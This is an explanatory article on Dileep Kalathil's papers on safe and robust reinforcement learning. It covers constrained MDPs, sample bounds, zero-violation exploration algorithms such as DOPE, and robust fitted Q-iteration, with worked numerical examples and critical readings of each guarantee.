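# Dileep Kalathil's research on safe and robust reinforcement learning

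## What safety means in Kalathil's papers

Dileep Kalathil is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Texas A&M University. He studies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, and its use in mobile robots, communication networks and power systems. His papers on safety, all co-written, typically pair an algorithm with a theorem about how well it performs.

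Kalathil's account of the problem has hardly changed since 2020. In the abstract for a UC Irvine seminar, *Reinforcement Learning with Robustness and Safety Guarantees*, he names two "fundamental sources of fragility" that reinforcement learning faces on real systems. The first is that a real system's parameters can be far from the nominal values on which the algorithm trained. The second is that a controller for any real system must meet some safety criteria, which most neural-network algorithms overlook. McGill University's notice of a 2020 talk has the same title and nearly the same wording. In a 2023 interview with Texas A&M Engineering, Kalathil said that algorithms in general should have "a robustness and safety guarantee", and that reinforcement learning especially needs one because it deals with cars, power systems and communication networks.

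Kalathil is concerned with familiar, physical harms. In *Towards a Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe Operation*, his slides for a project that the US National Science Foundation funded from 2019 to 2022, he lists collisions, falls and blackouts, and warns that an algorithm which only maximises reward can have "disastrous consequences". An engineer can define a collision or a blackout in advance and count how often it happens, and Kalathil's whole approach depends on this. In the UC Irvine abstract, a safe policy is one that keeps the *frequency* of undesirable states and expensive actions within limits.

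### A budget for expected cost

A reinforcement learning problem has states, actions and rewards. If the agent is a program that controls a power network, the state might be the voltages at various points, an action might be an adjustment to a piece of equipment, and the reward might rise as the cost of delivering power falls. After each action the system moves to a new state, partly by chance. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent starts without knowing the transition model. It tries actions, observes the results, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode with a fixed number of steps.

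An obvious way to add safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. That leaves the designer guessing at the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the agent pays it and carries on. Kalathil's papers instead use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps a second account. Each action in each state has a reward *r* and also a cost *c*, and the problem is to choose the policy π that will

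maximise E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₕ] subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₕ] ≤ *b*

where E is the average over all the ways an episode of *h* steps might turn out and *b* is the budget. There can be many costs, each with its own budget. In a power system, one cost might count the steps at which frequency or voltage leaves its tolerable range. In a radio network it might count transmissions, because interference and human safety both call for a cap on average radiated power. For a vehicle it might count steps spent too close to another vehicle.

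The budget applies to the average cost over episodes, so a policy can exceed it in some episodes and still count as safe. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each step with the voltage out of range has a cost of 1, and the budget is 5. One policy has the voltage out of range for exactly five steps in every episode. Another keeps it in range throughout half its episodes but has it out of range for all ten steps in the other half. Both have an expected cost of 5, so both are within the budget.

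The second policy can be the optimal one. Suppose a vehicle can take a fast road, with a total reward of 10 and a cost of 1 on each of ten steps, or a slow road, with a total reward of 4 and no cost. If it takes the fast road with probability *p*, its expected reward is 4 + 6*p* and its expected cost is 10*p*. Reward rises with *p*, and the budget of 5 limits *p* to one half, so the best safe policy is to choose either road with equal probability. In CMDPs generally, an optimal policy sometimes has to randomise to use up its budget exactly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

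Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) argue in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that the main deficiency of expected costs is that they limit only the average. An autonomous car, for example, must keep its distance at every moment, because a collision takes only a single time step and can happen even when the average distance is good. They conclude that constraints on expected costs cannot guarantee absolute safety.

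That is right for a budget like 5, but the constraint gets stricter as the budget shrinks. Since costs are never negative, a budget of *b* means that at most a fraction *b*/*k* of episodes can have a total cost of *k* or more. A budget of 0.1 limits the ten-step disaster to at most one episode in a hundred, and a budget of zero gives it probability zero. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state that ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure. So the protection depends largely on the budget the designer sets, and on whether any policy can meet it.

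Researchers accept a limit on average cost because it makes the problem tractable. For each state, action and step, let μ be the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at that step. Expected reward and expected cost are then both weighted sums of the μ's. Maximising one weighted sum while keeping others under a limit is a linear program, which computers have been able to solve efficiently for decades. At each step, the resulting policy chooses an action in a given state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total μ. A rule about the worst moment of every episode is harder to express this way.

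### Safety after learning

All of that assumes a known transition model. Kalathil first addressed the unknown case in *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020), written with Aria HasanzadeZonuzy, Archana Bura and Srinivas Shakkottai, also at Texas A&M. They asked how many samples an algorithm needs to produce a good constrained policy, where a sample is one observation of the state that follows a given state and action.

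Their definition of success requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's and every expected cost is at most ε over its budget. A policy can therefore meet the definition and still be slightly over budget. To offset this, a designer can lower each budget by ε beforehand, as long as some policy still meets the lower budgets.

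The simpler of their two algorithms needs a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action. The algorithm samples every state-action pair the same number of times and uses the observed proportions of next states to estimate the transition model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one could then find the best policy for the estimated model. With constraints, this can fail because there may be no policy that meets the budget in that model. For example, if the budget is 5 and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve in the real system is also exactly 5, a small sampling error might raise the lowest achievable cost in the estimated model to 5.01.

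The remedy is to plan optimistically. The algorithm draws a confidence interval around each estimated probability and considers every transition model that fits inside all the intervals. It then searches for the policy and model that together give the highest reward while staying within every budget. The real model lies in the set with high probability, and the authors assume that the real problem has a solution, so the search almost always finds one too. The search is still a linear program, with extra variables for where each action leads. The algorithms in Kalathil's robustness papers also plan over a set of models, but for the worst model in the set.

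For *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps and *N* constraints, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the theorem guarantees success with a total of

(256 / ε²) · *S*² · *A* · *H*³ · ln(12(*N* + 2)*SAH* / δ)

samples. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. Take 20 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10 and δ = 0.05. With one constraint the logarithm is ln(288,000), or about 12.57. With a hundred constraints it is ln(9,792,000), or about 16.10. A hundredfold increase in constraints thus raises the bound by about 28%. The reason is that the chance of a badly wrong estimate falls exponentially as samples accumulate. Spreading the permitted failure probability δ over a hundred constraints makes each one's share a hundred times smaller, and a modest number of extra samples pays for that.

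As HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out, this is good news for power grids and communication networks, which can have a great many constraints. But doubling the states from 20 to 40 multiplies the bound by more than four. With ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward, the bound for the toy problem above is about 257 billion samples. That is enough for even the worst problem of its size, and a typical problem surely needs far fewer, but nobody could plan data collection around it. Having any constraints at all also makes the bound larger. Without them, the analysis can work out the best action state by state, and the bound grows in proportion to *S*. The researchers could not do this for a CMDP, so they needed estimates that hold for all policies at once, which is where *S*² comes from.

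Sampling every state-action pair also conflicts with the goal of safety, since some of those pairs are dangerous. The paper raises this problem and offers a second algorithm that learns online, from ordinary episodes. Before each episode, the algorithm updates its estimate and solves the same optimistic problem, then follows the resulting policy during the episode. Here the theorem limits the number of episodes in which the policy falls outside the tolerances. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the limit is *S*²*AH*²/ε², or 8 million episodes for the toy problem.

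The theorem does not bound the constraint violation in those episodes. The paper explicitly allows the agent to violate its constraints while it learns, and the goal is to learn from as few samples as possible. Optimism probably increases the violation early on, because where data are scarce the algorithm plans as if costs were at the low end of the plausible range. Kalathil and other co-authors later worked on the harder problem of learning without any violation.

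The experiments use small grids of 9 or 25 squares, which an agent crosses to reach a goal. The agent either has a cap on its moves to the right or, on the smaller grid, must never enter a "bad" square. Both algorithms reached the optimal reward, averaged over 25 runs. The online one did consistently better on reward and on violations with fewer samples, apparently because it concentrated its samples on the squares that matter. These results support the theory on problems where one could write out the whole transition model by hand, but they are weak evidence about how the algorithms would perform on a power grid.

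The authors acknowledge this gap in a closing note. They warn that a policy is only as good as its training environment, and that their approach "does not provide sample-path constraints", meaning limits that hold within each run. A system under such a policy could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which might be completely unacceptable and, in a power system, might trip the breakers. Lin and colleagues raised the same concern six years later.

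### Other ways to define and enforce safety

In a survey revised in April 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. Most large-scale work on CMDPs uses neural networks and Lagrangian policy-gradient methods rather than linear programs. These methods multiply cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust the policy step by step to increase the total. The weight rises when cost is over budget and falls when it is under. In the two-roads example the right weight is 0.6, because 10 − 0.6 × 10 equals the slow road's 4. The fast road scores higher than the slow road at any weight below 0.6 and lower at any weight above it, which is why such methods tend to exceed the budget during training. Constrained policy optimization, a 2017 algorithm, limits this by keeping each update small and checking its predicted effect on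 cost. It guarantees that each new policy stays within budget up to a bounded error. Compared with this work, the 2020 paper's method is limited to smaller problems but comes with an explicit count of samples.

Other approaches change the safety requirement or how it is enforced. An action filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safe one if necessary. It would close the fast road altogether, but it needs a model good enough to recognise the danger. Control barrier functions, which come from control theory, give a condition that keeps the system inside a safe region if it holds at every step. Engineers can use one as a run-time filter, as a constraint during training or as a penalty in the reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) rates the penalty version as the simplest and the weakest in its guarantees.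 Risk-sensitive criteria focus on the worst outcomes. If the limit of 5 applied to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, the vehicle could take the fast road only 5% of the time instead of 50%. Lin and colleagues go further and train a separate emergency controller solely to make the probability of remaining in the safe region decline as slowly as possible. Most theoretical results in the field concern the final policy. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, safety during training typically requires additional assumptions, such as an initial policy that is already safe.

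## Exploring without breaking a safety constraint

To find a better policy, an agent has to try actions it knows little about, and some of those may be dangerous. In a simulator, mistakes harm nobody, so only the final policy has to be safe. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) learn from a generative model and plan with a slightly tighter constraint than the real one, so that the final policy satisfies the real one. On a real system, every policy the agent runs while learning must also be safe. The agent cannot tell in advance which policies are safe, because whether a policy satisfies the constraint depends on the transition model, which the agent is still learning.

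Researchers track two totals for such an agent. Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with always using the best safe policy. Total constraint violation adds up the amounts by which the expected cost of each episode's policy exceeds the budget. In 2020 Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta published algorithms for CMDPs that keep both totals growing no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, *K*. When *K* rises from 10,000 to a million, such a total can grow tenfold, so the average per episode falls to a tenth. This is a good result for reward, but the total harm from constraint violations may keep rising for as long as the agent learns.

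In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Kalathil and four colleagues at Texas A&M (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) presented two algorithms that keep regret at this rate while holding the violation to zero, or at least below a fixed limit. The algorithms, OptPess-LP and OptPess-PrimalDual, differ in how much the designer must know at the start.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

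OptPess-LP needs a baseline policy that the designer knows is safe, though it usually performs poorly. The baseline's expected cost must be strictly below the budget. How fast the agent can learn depends on the difference between the two, *g*.

After each episode, OptPess-LP updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. If the agent has tried an action *n* times in some state, the uncertainty about that action is proportional to 1/√*n*. The algorithm adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the estimated cost (pessimism), so a rarely tried action looks more dangerous than the data suggest. It also adds a larger multiple to the estimated reward (optimism), which makes the same action look more attractive.

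The algorithm then uses the pessimistic figures to estimate the baseline's cost. If this estimate is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget, the agent runs the baseline again. For example, if the baseline costs 1 and the budget is 5, the midpoint is 3. Early on, the pessimistic estimate might be 40, which is more than a ten-step episode could really cost. Once it drops below 3, a policy that mostly follows the baseline but occasionally takes other actions will also have a pessimistic cost within the budget. OptPess-LP then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those that meet this condition. As the agent collects data on the new actions, their pessimistic costs fall and more policies qualify.

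The best safe policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, which could make the regret large. The proof therefore considers a random mixture of the baseline and the best safe policy, weighted as far toward the best safe policy as the test allows. The reward bonus is large enough that the mixture's estimated reward is at least the best safe policy's true reward. The algorithm picks a policy whose estimated reward is at least as high as the mixture's, so the reward it loses relative to the best safe policy is at most the amount by which it overestimates its own policy. That overestimate shrinks with experience.

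The resulting theorem covers the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP uses is within the budget. Leaving out constants, logarithmic terms and a part that does not grow with *K*, regret is at most

*H*³ · √(*S*³*AK*) / *g*

for *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps.

OptPess-PrimalDual is for a designer who knows that some policy has a particular expected cost below the budget, but not which policy. The algorithm subtracts a safety margin from the budget and shrinks the margin roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the episode number. Like the Lagrangian methods described earlier, it adjusts a weight on cost, in this case by comparing the estimated cost with the tightened budget. Its cost estimates are optimistic, so the margin is its only source of pessimism. For any given weight, the problem becomes ordinary unconstrained reinforcement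 learning, which is quicker to solve than a linear program.

Regret grows at the same rate as for OptPess-LP, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent learns. That constant can be very large because it scales with the number of episodes before the margin is small enough for the tightened budget to be achievable. This number is about *H*⁴*S*³*A*/*g*², ignoring constants and logarithms, or 11.6 million episodes with 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates constraints in its initial episodes. Their total is also a net figure, so an episode two units under budget cancels one that is two units over. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, call this "cancel safety" and point out that it is weaker than safety in every episode. It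 is a poor measure for collisions, since driving carefully in later episodes does not undo a crash.

### How DOPE combines optimism and pessimism

Liu and colleagues proved their theorems but reported no experiments. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, again including Kalathil, implemented OptPess-LP in *DOPE* (2021) and found its performance "singularly bad", with the agent running the baseline for very long stretches. They concluded that OptPess-LP is so pessimistic about cost that it hardly explores. Their algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), keeps the inflated cost and the reward bonus, and adds the optimism about the transition model used in the 2020 paper on sample counts.

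Like the 2020 paper, DOPE first builds a confidence set of plausible transition models from intervals around the estimated probabilities. The intervals narrow as the agent gathers data, and they are narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1 than for those near 0.5.

Next it raises the estimated cost of each action in each state by an allowance for error in that estimate, plus *H* times the summed half-widths of the intervals for the possible next states. It then adds a bonus to the reward, made from the same two terms, each multiplied by at least *H*/*g*. For a ten-step episode and a gap of 4, the multiplier is 2.5 for uncertainty about transitions and 7.5 for uncertainty about costs.

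Finally, DOPE solves another linear program to choose a policy together with a transition model from the confidence set. It picks the pair with the highest boosted reward whose inflated cost is within the budget.

The last step looks reckless, because the algorithm is free to plan with a model that is kinder than reality. The inflated cost makes up for this. Suppose an action leads to either a good state or a bad one. The agent estimates the probabilities as 0.9 and 0.1, and each interval extends 0.02 either way. DOPE might plan with 0.92 and 0.08 when the truth is 0.88 and 0.12, which puts 0.04 too much probability on the good state. In a ten-step episode the remaining costs from the two states can differ by at most 10, so the plan understates the expected cost by at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. The inflation for this action is 10 × (0.02 + 0.02), which is also 0.4. The same reasoning applies at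 every step, and over a whole episode it gives

real expected cost ≤ planned cost + inflation ≤ budget.

In the earliest episodes the inflation is so large that possibly no policy passes, so DOPE runs the baseline for a number of episodes fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy in the run is safe. Regret is at most

*S* · *H*³ · √(*AK*) / *g*

again without constants and logarithms. This improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of √*S*, or about 4.6 for 21 states and 10 for 100 states. Bura and colleagues stress the double optimism, but the factor seems to come largely from the intervals. OptPess-LP allows the same error for every possible next state, so its total allowance for an action grows with *S*. DOPE allows less for unlikely states, and its total grows with √*S*. According to Kitamura and colleagues, Kihyun Yu and co-authors improved the bound by a further factor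 of √*H* in 2024.

### Tests on small problems

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and with OptCMDP, one of the 2020 algorithms that permit violations. Where possible, they also compared it with AlwaysSafe, a 2021 method that tightens the constraint by a rule of thumb. They averaged each result over 20 random runs.

The smallest problem is a "factored" CMDP, in which the safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest. It has three states in a circle, and at each of six steps the agent either moves to the next state or stays put. Staying has a safety cost of 1, with a budget of 3, and earns a reward equal to the state's number. (The paper calls this number a cost to minimise, but then the agent could keep moving and the constraint would never matter.) The best plan is to go to state 3 and stay there for three steps. DOPE reached square-root growth in regret sooner than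 OptPess-LP, and neither version of AlwaysSafe reached it in the episodes shown. OptCMDP had low regret but a large total constraint violation, while the other algorithms had no violations.

The second problem is media streaming. A wireless base station sends packets to a device that can store up to 20 of them, so the state is a number from 0 to 20. At each of ten steps, the station uses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The aim is to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baseline is the best policy when that limit is one. DOPE's regret grew linearly while the agent was running the baseline, then grew as a square root. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly at the end. OptCMDP learned fastest but went well over the limit, while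 DOPE and OptPess-LP never did.

DOPE's theory shows how long the baseline phase could be. Its length scales with *S*²*AH*⁴/*g*², and for streaming this is

21² × 2 × 10⁴ / 4² ≈ 551,000 episodes

before constants and logarithms. (An appendix puts the baseline's cost at 0.5 instead of 1, which would lower the figure to about 436,000.) This is a scaling term and not the length that the researchers measured. It does help to explain the difference between the two algorithms. The matching term for OptPess-LP is *S*³*AH*⁴ divided by either *g* or *g*², whichever is smaller, and it comes to about 46 million. DOPE's regret bound also becomes informative only at around 551,000 episodes. Before that it is higher than the most reward an agent could possibly lose.

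Both problems are rather mild tests of safety because the cost depends only on the action. An agent that had seen each action's cost once could stay within budget by counting, without knowing anything about transitions. A third problem, in an appendix, is more demanding. An agent manages a store with room for six items over a seven-day week, and its costs include storage, so they depend on how much stock is left from the day before. DOPE again had no violations, and its regret grew linearly during the baseline phase and followed a square-root curve afterward. OptPess-LP did not finish its baseline phase. The scaling term for this problem is at least 83,000 episodes of one week each, which are easy to simulate but would take a real shop about 1,600 years.

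The researchers also varied the baseline. A less cautious baseline gave slightly lower regret, although it leaves a smaller gap and therefore a worse bound. They conclude that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial.

### What the guarantee depends on

Bura and colleagues argue that the baseline assumption is necessary, and they are right. The agent has no data in the first episode, so any policy it chose for itself might violate the constraint. In practice, the baseline could be an existing controller that is safe but inefficient. Someone still has to establish that it is safe, because the theorem assumes this. The theorem also assumes that the baseline's exact cost is known, though Liu and colleagues show how to relax that requirement for OptPess-LP.

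The assumption makes the guarantee weakest in practice for the harms a designer would most want to rule out. Those harms call for a budget close to zero, because a limit on average cost gives strong protection only then, as the previous section explained. But the gap *g* can never be larger than the budget. If the streaming problem had a budget of 0.1, the scaling term for the baseline phase would be at least 882 million episodes. With a budget of zero, no baseline can be strictly below it, so the theorem does not apply.

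The guarantee also involves chance in two ways. First, it has a probability of up to 5δ of failing somewhere in the run, in which case the theorem puts no limit on the violation. This probability is easy to reduce. For the streaming problem over a million episodes, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million increases the relevant logarithm by only about 37%. Second, as the previous section explained, a safe policy can still go far over budget in a single episode, and more data will not change that. Bura and colleagues repeat the 2020 paper's warning about this and add that practical success will require "excellent domain knowledge" of where the method is suitable.

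The agent also learns the costs from observation. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow for random noise in these observations because the noise averages out, but a systematic error would not. If a sensor misses one voltage excursion in three, a policy with a recorded cost of 5 has a real cost of 7.5, and the algorithm will treat it as safe. Every episode must also follow the same transition model, or the agent will draw wrong conclusions from its past data.

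### Larger problems

DOPE keeps separate counts for every state, action and step, so it works only when there are few states. Bura and colleagues justified this limit by saying that theorists usually settle a basic problem for small finite cases first, and planned to extend the method to function approximation, where the agent generalises from some states to others. Other researchers have since made this extension in two ways.

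Kitamura and colleagues assume that a known list of *d* features describes each state and action, and that transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their algorithm gives higher probability to actions that score higher on a weighted sum of optimistic reward and pessimistic safety estimates. Before each episode, it searches for the smallest weight on safety that passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest permitted weight fails, it runs the baseline. With high probability, no episode violates the constraint. Regret still grows with √*K*, the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of *K*, and the computing time does not depend on the number of states.

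This removes the limit on the number of states, but the linear assumption is strong, and the regret bound grows with *d* to the power 2.5. The method is useful only if a short list of features captures how the system behaves. It still requires a safe baseline, and it handles only one constraint and a fixed starting state. In the team's experiments, both their algorithm and DOPE had zero constraint violation, but DOPE was usable only on small problems.

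*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious "prior" policy, which serves as the baseline and can come from a simulator or old data. SOOPER keeps the prior in reserve instead of running it for whole episodes at the start. At every step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent took its intended action and then followed the prior. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior takes over. The agent plans its exploration in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the prior would take over, so it learns to perform well without triggering the switch.

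Under this rule, an agent cannot offset a very costly episode with a harmless one, as the vehicle with two roads did in the previous section. Once an episode has used up its allowance, the agent must switch to the prior. Bad luck after the switch can still push the cost over budget, and the formal guarantee still concerns expected cost. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the constraint and average regret tends to zero.

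They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, the car met the safety constraint throughout training and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward. This is much better evidence of practical value than a three-state circle, but the theorem does not strictly cover it, because the proof requires a model whose uncertainty range always contains the truth. The researchers instead measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. The prior must also be safe under every model that the designer considers plausible at the outset. The race car's prior came from a simulator, so its safety depended on how closely the simulator matched the real car.

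## Preparing a policy for errors in its model

A policy that is safe in a simulator can fail on the real machine. Friction, mass, sensor noise and control delays differ somewhat between a simulated robot and a real one, and the real robot also wears out and encounters new terrain and weather. A policy trained on old data can fail too, because the system may have changed since the data were collected.

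More simulator data does not remove this danger, because more runs with the wrong friction only give a more exact estimate of the wrong model. DOPE can safely become less pessimistic with experience because its data comes from the system that the agent will control. In Kalathil's work on robustness, the designer instead decides in advance how wrong the model might be, and the policy stays equally cautious however much data it gets.

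### Planning for the worst model in a set

The framework is the robust Markov decision process, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui set out in 2005. It starts from a nominal model, meaning the simulator or data source on which the agent trains. The uncertainty set contains, for each state and action, every distribution over next states within a distance ρ of the nominal one. The number ρ is the radius of the set. The agent then looks for the policy π that achieves

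max over π of [ min over models *P* in the set of E(total reward under π and *P*) ]

It is as if an adversary saw the policy and then chose the model in which that policy does worst. Total reward is usually discounted here, so a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, for some γ just below 1.

Under an assumption called rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. This lets a planner work out the worst case one state at a time; without the assumption, the problem is NP-hard in general. But it also gives the adversary more freedom than nature has, since the adversary can make the floor slippery in one state and sticky in the next.

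Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 9. Kalathil and his co-authors measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the worst-case expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

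A dual formula gives the same answer without looking at any model except the nominal one. Let *V* be the value of the next state, and choose a cap η above which values do not count:

worst case = max over η of { E₀[min(*V*, η)] − ρ × (η − lowest possible *V*) }

where E₀ is the average under the nominal model. With a cap of 10, the average is still 9 and the deduction is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which leaves 7. A cap of 5 gives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 and a cap of 12 gives 9 − 2.4 = 6.6, so 10 is the best choice.

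The cap prevents an unlikely high value from hiding a risk. Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 18. The adversary first removes the 0.1 chance of 100, then takes another 0.1 from the middle outcome, and the worst case is again 7. The formula also gives 7, again with a cap of 10. In general, the best cap is the value at the 1 − ρ quantile, here the 80th percentile.

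### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu, Kalathil and colleagues, 2022) presents Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which is based on the dual formula. RFQI learns from a fixed set of records from the nominal model, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Nobody could collect data from every other model in the set, and reweighting the nominal data to imitate those models tends to give very noisy estimates.

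The ordinary, non-robust method is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. In each round, FQI adds the reward in each record to the discounted *Q* of the best action in the next state, then fits a new *Q* to these sums by least squares.

RFQI needs a cap for every state and action, and a large problem has far too many to calculate one by one. It therefore trains a single function *g*(*s*, *a*) to supply them all, by minimising the average over the records of

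max(*g* − *V*(*s*′), 0) − (1 − ρ) × *g*

where *s*′ is the next state. Panaganti and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing each cap separately, provided *g* is flexible enough. RFQI then fits the new *Q* to

*r* + γ × [ min(*V*(*s*′), *g*) − ρ*g* ]

In the first example, if we leave out reward and discount, a record that ends in the good state contributes 10 − 2 = 8, and one that ends in the bad state contributes 0 − 2 = −2. Least squares averages these to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7, which is the worst-case value. After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

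Finding the lowest possible *V* would mean searching the whole state space. To avoid this, the researchers assume that there is a fail-state, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave under any model. Since rewards are never negative, the lowest value is then zero, and the target can leave it out. The researchers consider the assumption mild, and it is for robots, since a robot that has fallen and cannot get up is in such a state.

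The theorem bounds how far the learned policy's worst-case value falls short of the best achievable one. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the shortfall is at most

γ^*K* / (1 − γ)² + √*C* · (√(6ε₁) + γε₂) / (1 − γ)² + [16 / (ρ(1 − γ)³)] · √(18*C* · ln(2|*F*||*G*| / δ) / *N*)

for *K* rounds and *N* records. *F* and *G* are the collections of functions from which RFQI picks *Q* and *g*, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how badly those collections can fit what they need to fit. The first term vanishes with more rounds and the third with more records, but the second remains.

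The constant *C* measures data coverage. No policy running in the nominal model can visit any state-action pair more than √*C* times as often as the pair appears in the data. If some policy visits a pair 100 times as often, *C* is at least 10,000, and keeping the third term equally small takes at least 10,000 times as many records as it would with perfect coverage. If the data leave out a pair that some policy can reach, there is no guarantee.

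Halving the radius ρ quadruples the number of records required. This is odd, because a small radius brings the problem closer to the ordinary one, where the comparable bound has no such factor. It is probably a weakness of the proof, since the analysis allows caps of up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), while no useful cap exceeds the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The bound is also extremely loose. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.5 and a million records, as in some of the experiments, the third term exceeds 110,000 even with perfect coverage, while total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

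### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments are therefore the better evidence of how RFQI performs. Panaganti and colleagues trained policies under nominal conditions, changed the simulator, and averaged the results over 20 seeded runs. They compared RFQI with FQI, two non-robust algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator (DQN and TD3), and "soft-robust" algorithms, which train on several models from the uncertainty set.

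In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The researchers changed the force of the cart's push and the length of the pole, and sometimes altered the action to simulate actuator noise. RFQI did better than FQI and DQN. When each action had a 40% chance of being disturbed, RFQI's reward was 75% higher than FQI's. RFQI only matched soft-robust DQN, but it used 100,000 records from one model, while soft-robust DQN needed fresh data from several.

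In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, FQI scored about 1,400 and RFQI 3,200 when the stiffness of the foot joint was raised from 0 to 15. RFQI was also more robust than FQI, TD3 and soft-robust DDPG to a stiffer leg joint, although TD3 did well close to nominal conditions. On a standard benchmark dataset, RFQI scored about 3,000 after a 30% change in joint damping, almost its undisturbed score, while FQI scored 1,400. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, RFQI stayed at around 5,500 when joint stiffness changed by more than 50%, while FQI fell to 4,300.

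RFQI did no better than FQI under changes to Hopper's actuator range and thigh stiffness, or to Half-Cheetah's joint damping and friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect the data were unrepresentative with respect to those parameters, and suggest that online methods might help.

In a later paper on online learning, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the agent interacts with the nominal environment and tries to keep its total worst-case loss small. But in that environment it may almost never reach the states that matter most under the worst model. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, any online algorithm may perform poorly because finding such a state can take exponentially many episodes. RFQI's coverage assumption rules out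 this problem.

### Choosing the set

Panaganti and colleagues chose the radius by trying values from 0.2 to 0.6 and keeping the best, which was 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. A designer cannot test values this way under conditions the system has not yet encountered.

Too large a radius makes the policy overcautious. Suppose the alternative to the gamble worth 10 or 0 is a state worth 8.5 for certain. With a radius of 0.2, the gamble's worst case is 7 and the alternative's is 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8, so the robust policy gambles. With a radius of 0.4, the worst cases are 5 and 5.1, so it takes the alternative. If the nominal model is right, that choice gives up an average of 0.5 each time. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the fixed radius as the main problem with existing deep robust methods, since it can make training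 unstable or policies too conservative, and proposes adapting the radius during training.

A more basic problem is that the set may leave out the errors the designer has in mind. Total variation measures how much probability moves but not how far. CartPole and Hopper follow deterministic equations of motion, so a slightly stiffer joint moves all the probability to a slightly different next state. The total variation distance between the old and new models is then 1, the maximum, and no radius below 1 covers the change. When the simulator instead adds actuator noise by replacing 40% of actions, at most 0.4 of the probability moves, which is within a radius of 0.5. So the theorem's uncertainty set covers the noise test but not the stiffness tests, where RFQI's success is purely empirical.

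The same set also includes errors that no engineer would expect. The adversary may move probability to any state, including the fail-state, so a radius ρ of 0.5 allows a model in which the robot has an even chance of collapsing at every step. In a deterministic simulator, the exact worst case is the next state's value multiplied by 1 − ρ. Robust planning is then ordinary planning with a heavier discount, 0.495 per step instead of 0.99. RFQI's neural networks only approximate this calculation, which may be part of why its policies are less short-sighted than a discount of 0.495 would make them. Under a Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability moves, a slightly stiffer joint would be a small error.

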